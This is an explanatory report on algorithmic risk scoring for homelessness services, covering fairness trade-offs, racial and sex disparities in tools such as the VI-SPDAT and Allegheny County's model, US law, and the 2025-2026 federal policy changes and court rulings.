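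Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, instead estimated how each household would do in each of four services: one-off prevention aid, emergency shelter, rapid rehousing and transitional housing (up to two years of housing with support). They used records from St. Louis, where agencies mostly helped whoever came first. The outcome was whether a household asked for help again within two years. Hotline calls that did not lead to a service counted as requests, so the measure included households that sought help when no places were available.

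An example with two households shows how the matching works. There is one place in transitional housing and one in rapid rehousing.

| | Risk of returning from rapid rehousing | Risk of returning from transitional housing |
|---|---|---|
| Household A | 60% | 50% |
| Household B | 40% | 20% |

An agency that gave the more intensive service to the household at higher risk would put A in transitional housing, and expected returns would total 0.9 (0.5 + 0.4). Putting B there instead would lower the total to 0.8 (0.6 + 0.2). Kube and colleagues solved this assignment problem for each of 166 weeks, limiting each service to the number of places it had actually filled that week.

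Across 10,043 households, the model predicted 2,855 returns under the real assignments and 2,611 under the best ones, a fall of 8.5%. (The paper reports 5.57%, which compares the 2,611 with the 2,765 households that actually returned.) Like household A, 21% of households had a higher predicted risk under the best assignments than under the real ones. Limiting each household's increase to five points reduced total predicted returns by almost as much.

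The differences between services are small for most households. Among those who could not use prevention aid, the largest group had a predicted risk of 39% in transitional housing, 43% in rapid rehousing and 46% in a shelter. Caseworkers may have chosen services for people based on reasons that were not recorded, and those choices could account for gaps of this size.

In *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery* (2023), the same researchers turned the predictions into simple rules that staff could apply and question. Households with at least two of an alcohol problem, a drug problem and a disability had a risk about six points lower in transitional housing than in rapid rehousing, so the rules gave them priority for transitional housing. Families with children but without two of these conditions did about three points better in rapid rehousing. The researchers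 had expected people with mental health problems to do better in transitional housing, but found the opposite and removed mental health from the list of conditions. Because they made this change after seeing the results, the rules may fit new applicants less well than the old data.

These predictions partly answer the critics' complaint that scores describe who people are and ignore what they need. They estimate which service would help a household most, and the matching takes account of which services have room. They use the same kinds of predictors that the critics dislike, including age, income, disability and substance use, so a model can rely on individual traits and still address need. But a lower predicted chance of returning is a narrow idea of need. It leaves out what people want, and Kube and colleagues accept that a real system should ask them and let staff override the result.

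The gains from matching are also limited. Even if every household in the St. Louis data had received the best service for it, with no limit on places, the predicted share asking for help again would have fallen only from 28.6% to 25%.

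## Which groups the scores rank higher or lower

A ranking can prevent more homelessness overall and still move women, older people or Black applicants down the list. Researchers have seldom checked for this. Only nine of the 57 papers that Moon and Guha reviewed examined fairness or bias. Their review does not include a later study of race and Allegheny County's housing score or an analysis of who gets prevention money in the San Francisco Bay Area.

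### Three kinds of fairness

People who call a score fair may mean any of these:

- **Equal scores for equal risk.** If 30% of the men with a given score become homeless, so do about 30% of the women with that score.
- **Equal error rates.** The tool misses the same share of future homeless people in each group, and wrongly flags the same share of those who stay housed.
- **Equal shares of help.** The same proportion of each group gets a place.

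These conflict when one group has a higher base rate than another. Suppose a city scores two groups of 1,000 people. Without help, 40% of group A and 20% of group B would become homeless. The tool gives everyone either a high score, meaning a 60% risk, or a low score, meaning a 10% risk, and these risks are correct for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who become homeless | 400 | 200 |
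| People with a high score | 600 | 200 |
| High scorers who become homeless | 360 | 120 |
| Future homeless people the tool misses | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| People who stay housed but get a high score | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The tool gives equal scores to people at equal risk, but among people who become homeless, it misses four times as large a share in group B as in group A. Group B also gets only 200 of the 800 places. If the city gave each group 400 places, it would pass over 200 people with a 60% risk to help 200 people with a 10% risk. The places would then go to 380 people who would otherwise become homeless, down from 480.

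A better model would shrink these gaps but could not close them unless it were perfect. In any group,

false alarm rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

For group A, this gives 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 40%. Two groups with the same precision but different base rates cannot have both the same recall and the same false alarm rate.

Choosing between several services adds another conflict. *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) used the St. Louis predictions of how each household would do in transitional housing, rapid rehousing or a shelter. On average, the best service lowered the predicted chance of returning by 7 percentage points compared with the worst for households without children, but by only 4 points for households with children.

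Suppose every household gets a service halfway between its best and its worst. Childless households then do 3.5 points better than their worst option and 3.5 points worse than their best, while for families both gaps are 2 points. The agency seems to favour childless households if we compare gains over the worst option, but families if we compare shortfalls from the best. No assignment can make both comparisons equal while the groups differ in how much the choice of service matters to them. In the St. Louis records, the two measures gave different results for which households the real assignments had favoured.

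An agency that uses risk to decide who gets help should at least give equal scores to people at equal risk, because a score that corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups is a poor guide to anyone's risk. But the agency can test for this only with the outcomes it records.

### Race and the VI-SPDAT questionnaire

Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, examined assessments from 2014 to 2018 in four communities in Oregon, Washington and Virginia. Their pooled results cover the three communities that used the standard VI-SPDAT. Among single adults, 63.4% of White people scored at least 8, the threshold for a supportive housing assessment, compared with 57.9% of people of colour.

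People of colour had 24% lower odds of getting a high score than white people (odds ratio 0.76, confidence interval 0.67 to 0.85). Wilkey and colleagues describe them as 32% less likely to get one, but the difference in likelihood was about 9%, since 57.9% of people of colour got a high score, compared with 63.4% of white people. The odds ratio varied by place, and was 0.53 in Roanoke, Virginia, and 0.84 in the county around Portland, Oregon. Among families the pooled odds ratio was 0.98, which is no real difference.

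White single adults were more likely to get the point on eight of the questionnaire's 16 scored parts, including substance use, mental health and medication. People of colour were more likely to get it on three: sleeping outdoors, lacking meaningful daily activities and struggling with self-care.

Answers to some VI-SPDAT questions depend on a person's access to treatment. One question gives a point to people who do not take medication that a doctor has said they should be taking, so someone who has never seen a doctor is unlikely to get the point. Other answers depend on trust. The questionnaire gives a point if the person became homeless because of an abusive relationship or because relatives or friends forced them out. Wilkey and colleagues suggest that Black people may be less willing to blame relatives who share their hardships, and they cite research finding that women of colour under-report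 domestic violence. Hiding a problem also lowers a person's priority, and in Minnesota interviews that Wilkey and colleagues cite, staff said that clients had learned to hide their problems because earlier programmes turned troubled people away.

Wilkey and colleagues could not test these explanations because they had people's scores but no data on what later happened to those people. People of colour might have scored lower because they had less need.

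*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) compares the VI-SPDAT scores of single adults in Allegheny County with the scores that the county's first records-based model would have given them. Black clients averaged 7.5 on the VI-SPDAT questionnaire and White clients 8.4, but on the model's ten-point scale Black clients averaged 6.5 and White clients 6.3. Overall, 14.5% of Black clients and 17.6% of White clients got a place with a housing provider. Staff treated Black and White clients alike when they had the same VI-SPDAT score, so this gap seems to have come largely from the questionnaire.

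This is stronger evidence of bias than a gap in scores alone, as long as the county's records are a sound measure. Cheng and colleagues also cite studies by Cronley and by Petry and colleagues that found racial bias in the VI-SPDAT.

By the end of 2020, HUD had acknowledged in its *COVID-19 Homeless System Response* that tools often regarded as best practice did not ensure racial equity. HUD also began a demonstration project on racial equity in coordinated entry, according to Moses and Oliva. The Los Angeles project described in USC's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) kept an interview but revised the wording of its questions, how staff conduct it, and the scoring.

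### What health and jail records measure

Using agency records avoids asking people awkward questions, but the records reflect contact with services as well as need. A psychiatric admission requires that a person is ill, that they seek help or are brought in, and that a hospital has a bed. A jail booking depends on where the police patrol as well as on what the person did.

Suppose two groups each include 100 people with the same serious illness. Hospitals admit 30 people from one group and 15 from the other, which lives further away and distrusts doctors. A model that predicts admissions perfectly will estimate the second group's risk as half the first's. The model will still pass a test of equal scores for equal risk, because the test uses the same admission records. The error shows up only if someone measures illness another way, such as by examining a random sample of people.

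Allegheny County has a related problem because its health records depend on Medicaid. Its Department of Human Services therefore trained its models of psychiatric admissions and frequent emergency visits only on people enrolled in Medicaid during the year of their assessment. This is better than counting everyone else as healthy, but it leaves out 4,335 of the 18,008 assessments, or about 24%.

The department was reassured that the Medicaid group looked much like the full group. Women made up 51% of it, compared with 50% of everyone, and Black people 57%, compared with 53%. But the county's figures also show who dropped out:

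| Recorded race | All assessments | Medicaid-enrolled | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9,540 | 7,815 | 82% |
| White | 7,285 | 5,722 | 79% |
| Other | 613 | 99 | 16% |
| Missing | 570 | 37 | 6% |

The two health models therefore learned almost nothing about people the county records as neither Black nor White. Perhaps few of them have Medicaid, or perhaps the county often learns a person's race from Medicaid enrolment. Either way, 99 assessments are too few to check whether these models work for that group.

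The problem continues when staff use the score, because a year without insurance could look the same in the model's data as a year of good health.

### People with few records

For people with too little data on record, the county's shorter interview uses the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the model's outcomes. Cheng and colleagues report that, from 2020, staff had to use the interview if a person was new to the county's database, had arrived in the county within the last 90 days, had not lived there consistently, or was fleeing domestic violence. The person then got whichever score was higher.

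These rules protect some but not all people from a low score that only reflects missing data. The database check required a person to have had an identification number for at least 90 days. An uninsured man with an old shelter record would pass it, even if the county had no data on his health.

White clients had less information in their records than Black clients, partly because they used fewer county services. Staff interviewed 24.5% of White clients and 11.8% of Black clients. A fuller record can raise a person's priority for housing, so people without records may be at a disadvantage. In policing or child welfare, a fuller record can work against a person, and critics often worry that public databases expose poor Black people to extra scrutiny.

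Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single adults made between January 2018 and March 2022, about a third of them after the county adopted the model. They looked at who enrolled with a housing provider, though people who enroll do not always move in.

| Share of single adults enrolled | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| After the model | 19.5% | 23.3% |
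| After the model, interviewed | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The racial gap in enrollment did not shrink, even though the model gave Black and White clients similar scores. Black and White clients whom staff scored with the model alone enrolled at similar rates. The remaining gap was mostly among clients who answered interview questions from a questionnaire the county had dropped, partly because of concerns about bias.

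But only 399 people had the interview, and chance could explain the gap once Cheng and colleagues accounted for age, chronic homelessness and other eligibility factors. White clients were somewhat more likely to be chronically homeless or disabled, which gives access to more programmes. The pandemic also changed housing services in the same period. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real improvement, but they show that groups with equal scores do not necessarily receive equal shares of help.

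One of the study's authors led the development of the county's model. The county could comment on the paper before publication but could not block it.

An earlier audit could not have found this problem, because it tested predictions of hospital and jail use before any caseworker had acted on a score, and it predates the homelessness model that now has half the weight. The county commissioned the audit from the firm Eticas before the launch. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues, 2020) compared results by race, sex, age, disability and veteran status, separately for single adults and families. It looked especially at false negatives, people at high risk who get low scores, because these mistakes can deny help to groups that are already disadvantaged. The county says the audit raised few concerns.

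### Why women lost places in Allegheny County's ranking

The 2026 update added that homelessness model. The county compared the people most likely to get housing under each version, which means single adults with a score of 10 and families with a score of 7 or more:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults: women | 30% | 23% |
| Single adults: men | 68% | 77% |
| Single adults: Black | 52% | 53% |
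| Families: headed by women | 83% | 71% |
| Families: headed by men | 17% | 29% |
| Families: Black | 58% | 56% |

The share of women among top-scoring single adults fell by almost a quarter under the update. The county's conclusion that the update does not substantially shift who gets housing fits the racial figures but not this drop.

The county attributes this to the gap in recorded homelessness, which is 38% for men and 26% for women. If the score is meant to find people who will be on the street or in a shelter, the old version ranked too many women highly and the update corrected this. Women were about 36% of the single adults in the data that Cheng and colleagues used. If the 38% and 26% rates applied to them, women would be about 28% of the single adults who become homeless. Their 23% share at the very top of the list is not surprising, because a group with a lower average risk usually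 makes up an even smaller share of the people at highest risk.

The argument that the update creates an error depends on the county's measure of homelessness, which counts only shelter use and contact with outreach workers. Researchers who study women's homelessness have long argued that women more often stay with relatives, friends or a partner, sometimes an abusive one, and so appear less often in shelter data. Of every 100 women assessed, 74 had no recorded homelessness in the following year. If 12 of those 74, about one in six, were homeless in ways the county did not record, and none of the men were, the gap between the sexes would disappear.

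Some of the 12-point gap in Allegheny County probably reflects who uses shelters, but a gap this large probably also reflects a real difference in homelessness between men and women. In British Columbia, whose count includes some couch surfers, two-thirds of homeless people are still men. The county could estimate how much of the gap comes from shelter use by contacting a random sample of the men and women who disappear from its records and asking where they are sleeping.

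The update widened an existing difference between women's and men's scores. Cheng and colleagues found that, under the old version, women scored about half a point lower on the ten-point scale than men of the same race, age, disability status and history of chronic homelessness. The county's report also has no figures on whether a score of 10 means the same risk for women as for men, which would be the most direct test of the new version. Women fleeing violence have some protection outside the score, because they belong to a priority group and staff can use the interview.

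### Who gets priority around San Francisco Bay

Prevention programmes in Oakland and five Bay Area counties score applicants with a questionnaire of 14 to 20 items. Applicants get priority if they score above a local threshold or have been homeless in the past two years. Klingmann and Gross analysed about 55,000 applications from May 2021 to July 2025.

| Applicants | Share given priority |
|---|---|
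| All | 61% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 75% |
| Black | 67% |
| With children in the household | 66% |
| Without children | 58% |
| Asian | 49% |

Some of these differences come directly from the points. Every programme gives points for having a child or an older person in the household, and San Francisco and Napa County also gave points to applicants aged 18 to 24. Other differences come from applicants' histories. Applicants who had been homeless in the past two years got priority automatically, and this included 44% of the youngest applicants and 28% of Black applicants, compared with 21% of all applicants.

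Klingmann and Gross warn that these gaps do not show that the questionnaire is biased. Black Americans are about five times as likely as White Americans to experience homelessness, so a tool that gave equal scores for equal risk could well give Black applicants priority more often. Testing for bias would require knowing which applicants later became homeless, but the analysis covers only who applied, who got priority and who was paid.

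The higher priority for families is harder to explain by risk. Most homeless people in the United States are adults without children, and most are men, whereas 57% of the applicants were women and 39% had children at home. A city may reasonably want to protect children first, but then the points reflect that preference as well as estimated risk, and the programme should say so.

The questionnaire also cannot help people who never apply. People aged 62 or over head 30% of the low-income renter households that spend more than half their income on rent, but are only 15% of applicants. In San Francisco, Asian people head 31% of such households and are 17% of applicants. Klingmann and Gross suggest that language barriers, stigma, lack of information and fear of immigration authorities may keep some people from applying. These differences in who applies are larger than many of the differences the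 score produces.

The differences between groups change again after scoring, because some groups with priority receive money more often than others. Among applicants with priority, 60% of Hispanic people, 47% of White people and 44% of those aged 18 to 24 had received money when the researchers collected their data. Some people no longer needed help, and staff could not reach others. Even so, 37% to 38% of young applicants, Black and Hispanic applicants and families with children received money, compared with 33% of all applicants.

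### Whether to use age, sex and race as inputs

The main argument for including these traits is accuracy. Half of the people Allegheny County assessed were women. A model with no information about them would give everyone a risk of 32%, which is 6 points too high for the women and 6 points too low for the men. Adding sex as a predictor would correct both errors.

Other inputs can often provide most of the same predictive information, as detailed records did in the British Columbia model. Allegheny County could rerun its model without sex to see how much accuracy it would lose.

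Accuracy matters less if the difference between men and women comes from how homelessness is recorded. If women avoid shelters because they feel unsafe there, a model that uses sex will learn from shelter records that being a woman lowers the risk of homelessness, and will rank women lower. Including sex also means that a man and a woman with the same history can get different scores because of a group average neither can change.

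Some researchers want housing algorithms to make up for past discrimination, which would require using race, or something closely linked to it, to raise some people's priority. Wilkey and colleagues propose giving more weight to the items that people of colour report more often. But a model that includes race only to improve its forecasts can raise or lower a group's scores. In interviews cited by Cheng and colleagues, service providers put vulnerability ahead of race, while policymakers wanted to reduce racial gaps in access to housing.

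A model that does not use race as an input can still score racial groups differently, because arrests and neighbourhoods are linked to race in the United States. An agency therefore needs to record race to check the scores for racial differences. Cheng and colleagues could compare Black and White clients only because the county held data on race, which the model they studied did not use.

US law restricts these choices. The Fair Housing Act bans housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and the presence of children in a household. It does not cover age, but the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bans age discrimination in federally funded programmes, with exceptions. Wilkey and colleagues quote a 2017 HUD notice that went further, barring communities from using an assessment tool that would discriminate on any of these grounds, including age, or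 on sexual orientation, gender identity or marital status.

Governments must also follow the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Courts are strictest about race. A county that sorts people by race must show that the practice is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions made that harder. Treating people differently by sex requires a very persuasive justification, while governments have far more freedom to use age. So points for being over 60 are much easier to defend in court than points for being Black or a woman.

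A tool that uses none of these traits can still raise legal problems if it puts one group at a disadvantage and the agency cannot justify it. This is called disparate impact, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that people can sue over it under the Fair Housing Act. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority. The order does not overturn the ruling, so applicants and advocacy groups can still sue, but they can expect less help from the federal government.

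Allegheny County's new model may carry more legal risk than its old one. The demographic inputs now include race and ethnicity, and the homelessness model kept all but one of those inputs, so it must still use at least one on race or ethnicity. The county's report does not explain why it made the change or how much accuracy it gained. Because the racial shares at the top of the list hardly moved, the gain would have to be substantial to justify the legal risk.

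## How governments use the scores

Even a fair and accurate ranking does not add homes. Critics fear that officials who can show they choose recipients well may see less need to pay for more housing. Virginia Eubanks made this argument in *Automating Inequality* (2018) about Los Angeles, where agencies then ranked people with the VI-SPDAT questionnaire.

Some of the people Eubanks met got an apartment through coordinated entry, while others gave a stranger intimate details about their lives and got nothing. One man in his sixties who lived in a tent suspected that he was too healthy to score highly. Eubanks argued that such tools let better-off people keep their distance from decisions about who stays homeless. She quoted Gary Blasi, a retired law professor, who called homelessness a carpentry problem, not a systems engineering one. She also objected that federal rules let agencies give the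 police some of the data without a warrant.

Her reporting is good evidence that many people gave up privacy and got no home in return, but weaker evidence that scoring drew money away from housing. In November 2016, after coordinated entry had begun, Los Angeles city voters approved $1.2 billion in bonds, mainly for supportive housing. Four months later, county voters approved a sales tax to pay for homelessness services. They might have approved more if nobody had promised them an efficient system, but having a way to ration housing clearly did not make Los Angeles stop paying for it.

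### What workers and homeless people said about a housing score

For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), Kuo, Jones and colleagues interviewed 21 people in one American county: four county workers who ran its housing score, five staff of non-profit services, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. The paper does not name the county, but the tool it describes has the same three outcomes, ten-point score and back-up interview as the first version of the Allegheny Housing Assessment.

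Many homeless people have trouble reading, so the researchers used comic strips. Each of the eight strips covered one decision in the tool's design and left a panel blank. Participants said what they thought should happen, and then the researchers revealed what the county had done.

Some participants rejected ranking people at all. They wanted the county to provide more housing, or to help people as soon as they became homeless instead of waiting to see who came to harm. Others accepted that the most vulnerable should go first but thought the score picked the wrong people. One service provider argued that a young woman newly alone on the street was in more danger than someone who had been homeless for years, but would score close to zero. Another suspected that the tool's hospital and jail outcomes measured homeless people's cost to public agencies more than their suffering.

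A county worker said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need", and described someone who goes to the emergency room every week for two years and then stops because he has moved into a tent. His record looks better even though his health has probably got worse.

The shortage affected even people with the top score. Workers said that some of these people had gone into rapid rehousing because it was more available than supportive housing, and that some had traumatic experiences there.

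Workers also felt unable to correct the score. One had a client with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored three. Workers could run the back-up interview or file a special request, but they said managers discouraged both. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services states that staff can always raise a case when the score looks wrong, though this option may be hard to use in practice.

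The interview is also poor at predicting future homelessness, the outcome that now counts most. The county reports an AUC of only 0.55 for that outcome, compared with 0.70 or higher for each of the three harms.

Participants complained that the county had stopped asking for their views once the tool was running. The county's own list of consultations supports them. It includes five focus groups with homeless clients in January and February 2020 and ends that May, three months before the launch. Workers said their supervisor had been told not to ask how the model produced its scores. The county's documents also conflict on whether the model uses race. The FAQs it published in January 2026 say the model does not, while its technical report from the same month lists race among the inputs. The FAQs may be out of date.

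This is a small study, and the researchers found the homeless participants through county workers and service providers, so people who avoid services are probably missing. The researchers also showed participants some of each other's comments, which may have made opinions look more uniform than they were. The interviews are convincing about how the score can go wrong in particular cases, but they cannot show whether the county would have spent more on housing without the score.

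### Scores as evidence of a shortage

Model builders reply to critics that a score can make a housing shortage harder to ignore. Allegheny County says its tool will help document the gap between its housing supply and the number of high-risk people eligible for it. In 2019 that gap was about 1,200 units.

The number of households left without housing is the number assessed minus the units that came free, so a county can calculate it without a risk score. A model can add an estimate of what the shortage leads to. In the county's data, about 32% of people who got no housing used a shelter or met an outreach worker within a year. At that rate, about 380 of 1,200 unserved households would be recorded as homeless again. A county could put that figure in a budget request, along with the expected jail bookings and hospital stays.

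The published score is much less useful for documenting need because it sorts people into ten equal groups. If the county redraws the groups whenever it updates the model, about one person in ten will get the top score whether need has doubled or halved. To document need, the county would have to publish the estimated risks themselves.

The FAQs cite the 1,200-unit gap as a reason to give the limited places to the most vulnerable households. That is reasonable in a document about a ranking tool, but critics complain that it turns a figure that could support a case for more housing into a reason to rank people carefully.

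The county's supportive housing shrank by more than a third between 2020 and 2025, while it was introducing and using the score. The timing fits the critics' fears but is weak evidence, because the county depends on federal grants, and the pandemic and rising costs could also have reduced the number of beds. According to the FAQs, the figures that inform federal funding decisions are the annual count of homeless people and the number of local beds. If so, a better or worse risk score would have little direct effect on how much money the county receives.

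### The federal turn towards treatment

American federal policy since July 2025 is the clearest recent case of a government treating personal conditions as the causes of homelessness. President Trump's executive order *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (2025) states that the overwhelming majority of people living on the streets are addicted to drugs, mentally ill or both, and that earlier programmes failed to address the "root causes" of homelessness. It does not mention rents, vacancies or a shortage of homes.

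The order tells federal agencies to:

- end support for Housing First, "to the extent permitted by law";
- take steps to make people with addiction or serious mental illness use treatment as a condition of taking part in housing programmes;
- encourage civil commitment, meaning court-ordered treatment, including for people on the streets who cannot care for themselves;
- consider favouring places that enforce bans on street camping when they award grants.

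The order's evidence is how common these conditions are among homeless people. It says nearly two-thirds report having regularly used hard drugs at some time in their lives, and as many report mental health conditions. The drug figure includes people who stopped years ago and people who started after losing their homes. Even figures on current illness would not show how far treatment could reduce homelessness. In the hypothetical expensive city, curing every ill renter prevented between none and half of the cases. The order also starts from the 274,224 people counted outdoors on one night in January 2024, a little over a third of all the homeless people counted that night.

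Treatment can still be a good idea, because addiction kills people and remains a plausible reason for rising homelessness in British Columbia. But the order assumes an answer to what causes homelessness, which researchers have not settled, and makes housing depend on that answer.

### The court rulings

HUD tried to apply the new policy through its Continuum of Care programme, which spends about $4 billion a year and pays for most of the housing run through coordinated entry. In November 2025 it announced funding rules that capped renewal money for permanent housing and rewarded projects that set conditions for residents. States, local governments and non-profits sued. HUD withdrew the rules and issued similar ones in December, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island (2025) blocked HUD from replacing the earlier funding terms during the case.

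Judge Mary McElroy, a Trump nominee, set aside both sets of rules on 29 June in *State of Washington v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (McElroy, 2026). She found that HUD had not seriously considered the funding gaps it would create or the people who would become homeless as a result. HUD had also missed a legal deadline for changing the terms.

HUD had already issued a third version that month, setting aside $1.3 billion for new projects, with an emphasis on transitional housing and support services. On 7 August, in a second case with the same name, McElroy threw out that version too. The law names permanent supportive housing, and rapid rehousing for families, as proven ways to reduce homelessness. HUD may reward other approaches only if research shows that they work and the public has had a formal chance to comment. HUD had not given the public that chance.

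An appeals court put the August ruling on hold on 16 September (Raymond, 2026, *Trump administration can proceed with homelessness program overhaul, US court rules*). HUD promptly reopened the competition with a deadline of 30 September. By then it was also consulting the public on the kinds of project it wanted to reward, but the consultation closed on 13 October, nearly two weeks after applications were due (Grigas and Moore, *HUD releases funding opportunity for Continuum of Care Program*).

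On 20 November the Rhode Island court ruled against HUD again. The National Homelessness Law Center's *Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time* (2026) says that the ruling stops HUD from making the changes and from tying the money to compliance with Trump's executive orders. The group, which represented some of the plaintiffs, also says the changes would have forced at least 97,000 people back into homelessness, an estimate from the plaintiffs' side of the case. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Win in Lawsuit Blocking Trump Administration's Latest Attempt* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, itself a plaintiff, confirms that the court struck down key parts of the 2026 rules.

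The June and August rulings do not settle what causes homelessness, because McElroy decided both cases on how HUD had made its decisions. She did describe Housing First as evidence-based. She also refused to ban HUD permanently from trying again, so a later attempt that followed the proper steps could survive.

### Whether risk scores played a part

Risk scores played no visible part in this change of policy. Neither the executive order nor the June or August ruling mentions them. The order relies on simple percentages, which anyone can misread as causes without a model. Critics therefore cannot fairly blame predictive scoring for the change, although someone could use a published list of predictors headed by addiction to defend it.

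A change in housing policy can change what the scores do. Under Housing First, a record of psychiatric admissions can move a person up the list for a home with no treatment conditions. If the home comes with compulsory treatment, the same record moves them up the list for a place they may have to refuse or could lose. The model and its accuracy would be the same in both cases. An agency that adopts a score should therefore consider how a later government could use it.

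The order also tells officials to allow or require homelessness programmes to collect health information, and to make them share it with the police where the law permits. Eubanks had warned about police access seven years earlier. If homeless people expect the police to see their answers about drug use, fewer will answer honestly and some will avoid services. Scores would then miss more of the people who were already being missed, according to participants in Kuo and colleagues' study.

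### The direction in the United Kingdom

British projects have concentrated on prevention, as in the English councils' trial of phone calls to flagged households. Computer Weekly's *Prince William charity and Salesforce set up data lab to tackle homelessness* (June 2026) reported the launch of a Homelessness Data Lab. Its partners are Homewards, Prince William's homelessness programme; the software company Salesforce; and LandAid, a charity backed by the property industry. They want to use data technology to predict and prevent homelessness.

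That aim doesn't specify which data the lab will use, and the choice will determine how far the critics' objections apply. Data on rent arrears, benefit shortfalls and council tax debts, like those in Newcastle's model, would identify money problems that a council can help with. Using health and police records might rank people more accurately, but it would bring in the problems of trust and missing records that affect the American tools. A lab with property industry partners might also add information on landlords and buildings, which few prediction projects have had.

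In June 2025, while councils were testing predictive tools, the British government promised £39 billion over ten years for social and affordable housing in England. This gives no obvious support to the fear that governments will use prediction as a substitute for building homes, but as in Los Angeles, it shows only that the two can happen together.

### How to test whether scoring displaces housing

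The critics' evidence consists mostly of interviews, reporting from particular places and reviews of how researchers design algorithms. None of these methods can measure what a government would have spent on housing if it had never adopted a score. A direct test would compare housing budgets in places that adopted scores at different times:

effect of scoring = change in spending where scoring began − change in spending elsewhere

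Suppose local spending on low-cost housing rises from $40 to $50 per resident in counties that adopt a score and from $40 to $56 in similar counties that do not. The estimated effect of adopting a score is −$6 per resident, which would support the critics. An estimate near zero would count against them, and a positive one would support the officials who hope to use scores to document need. Researchers would also need to count new homes, because building costs vary.

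Comparing spending between places with and without scores could mislead if places adopt scores when their shortage is getting worse, since the shortage could also push spending up or strain the budget. Researchers should therefore check that spending in the two groups moved together before the scores were introduced. The comparison is also harder with American data because HUD made coordinated entry compulsory everywhere. The best opportunities are probably the staggered introduction of coordinated entry during the 2010s and the later switch by a few counties from questionnaires to models.

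An experiment could test the effect on attention more cheaply. Researchers could give several hundred local officials the same description of a housing shortage and tell a randomly chosen half that a new tool identifies the people at highest risk. Each official would then divide an imaginary budget among building homes, services and better assessment. If the officials told about the tool put less into building, this would support the critics' explanation, though researchers would need to study real budgets to learn how much the effect matters.
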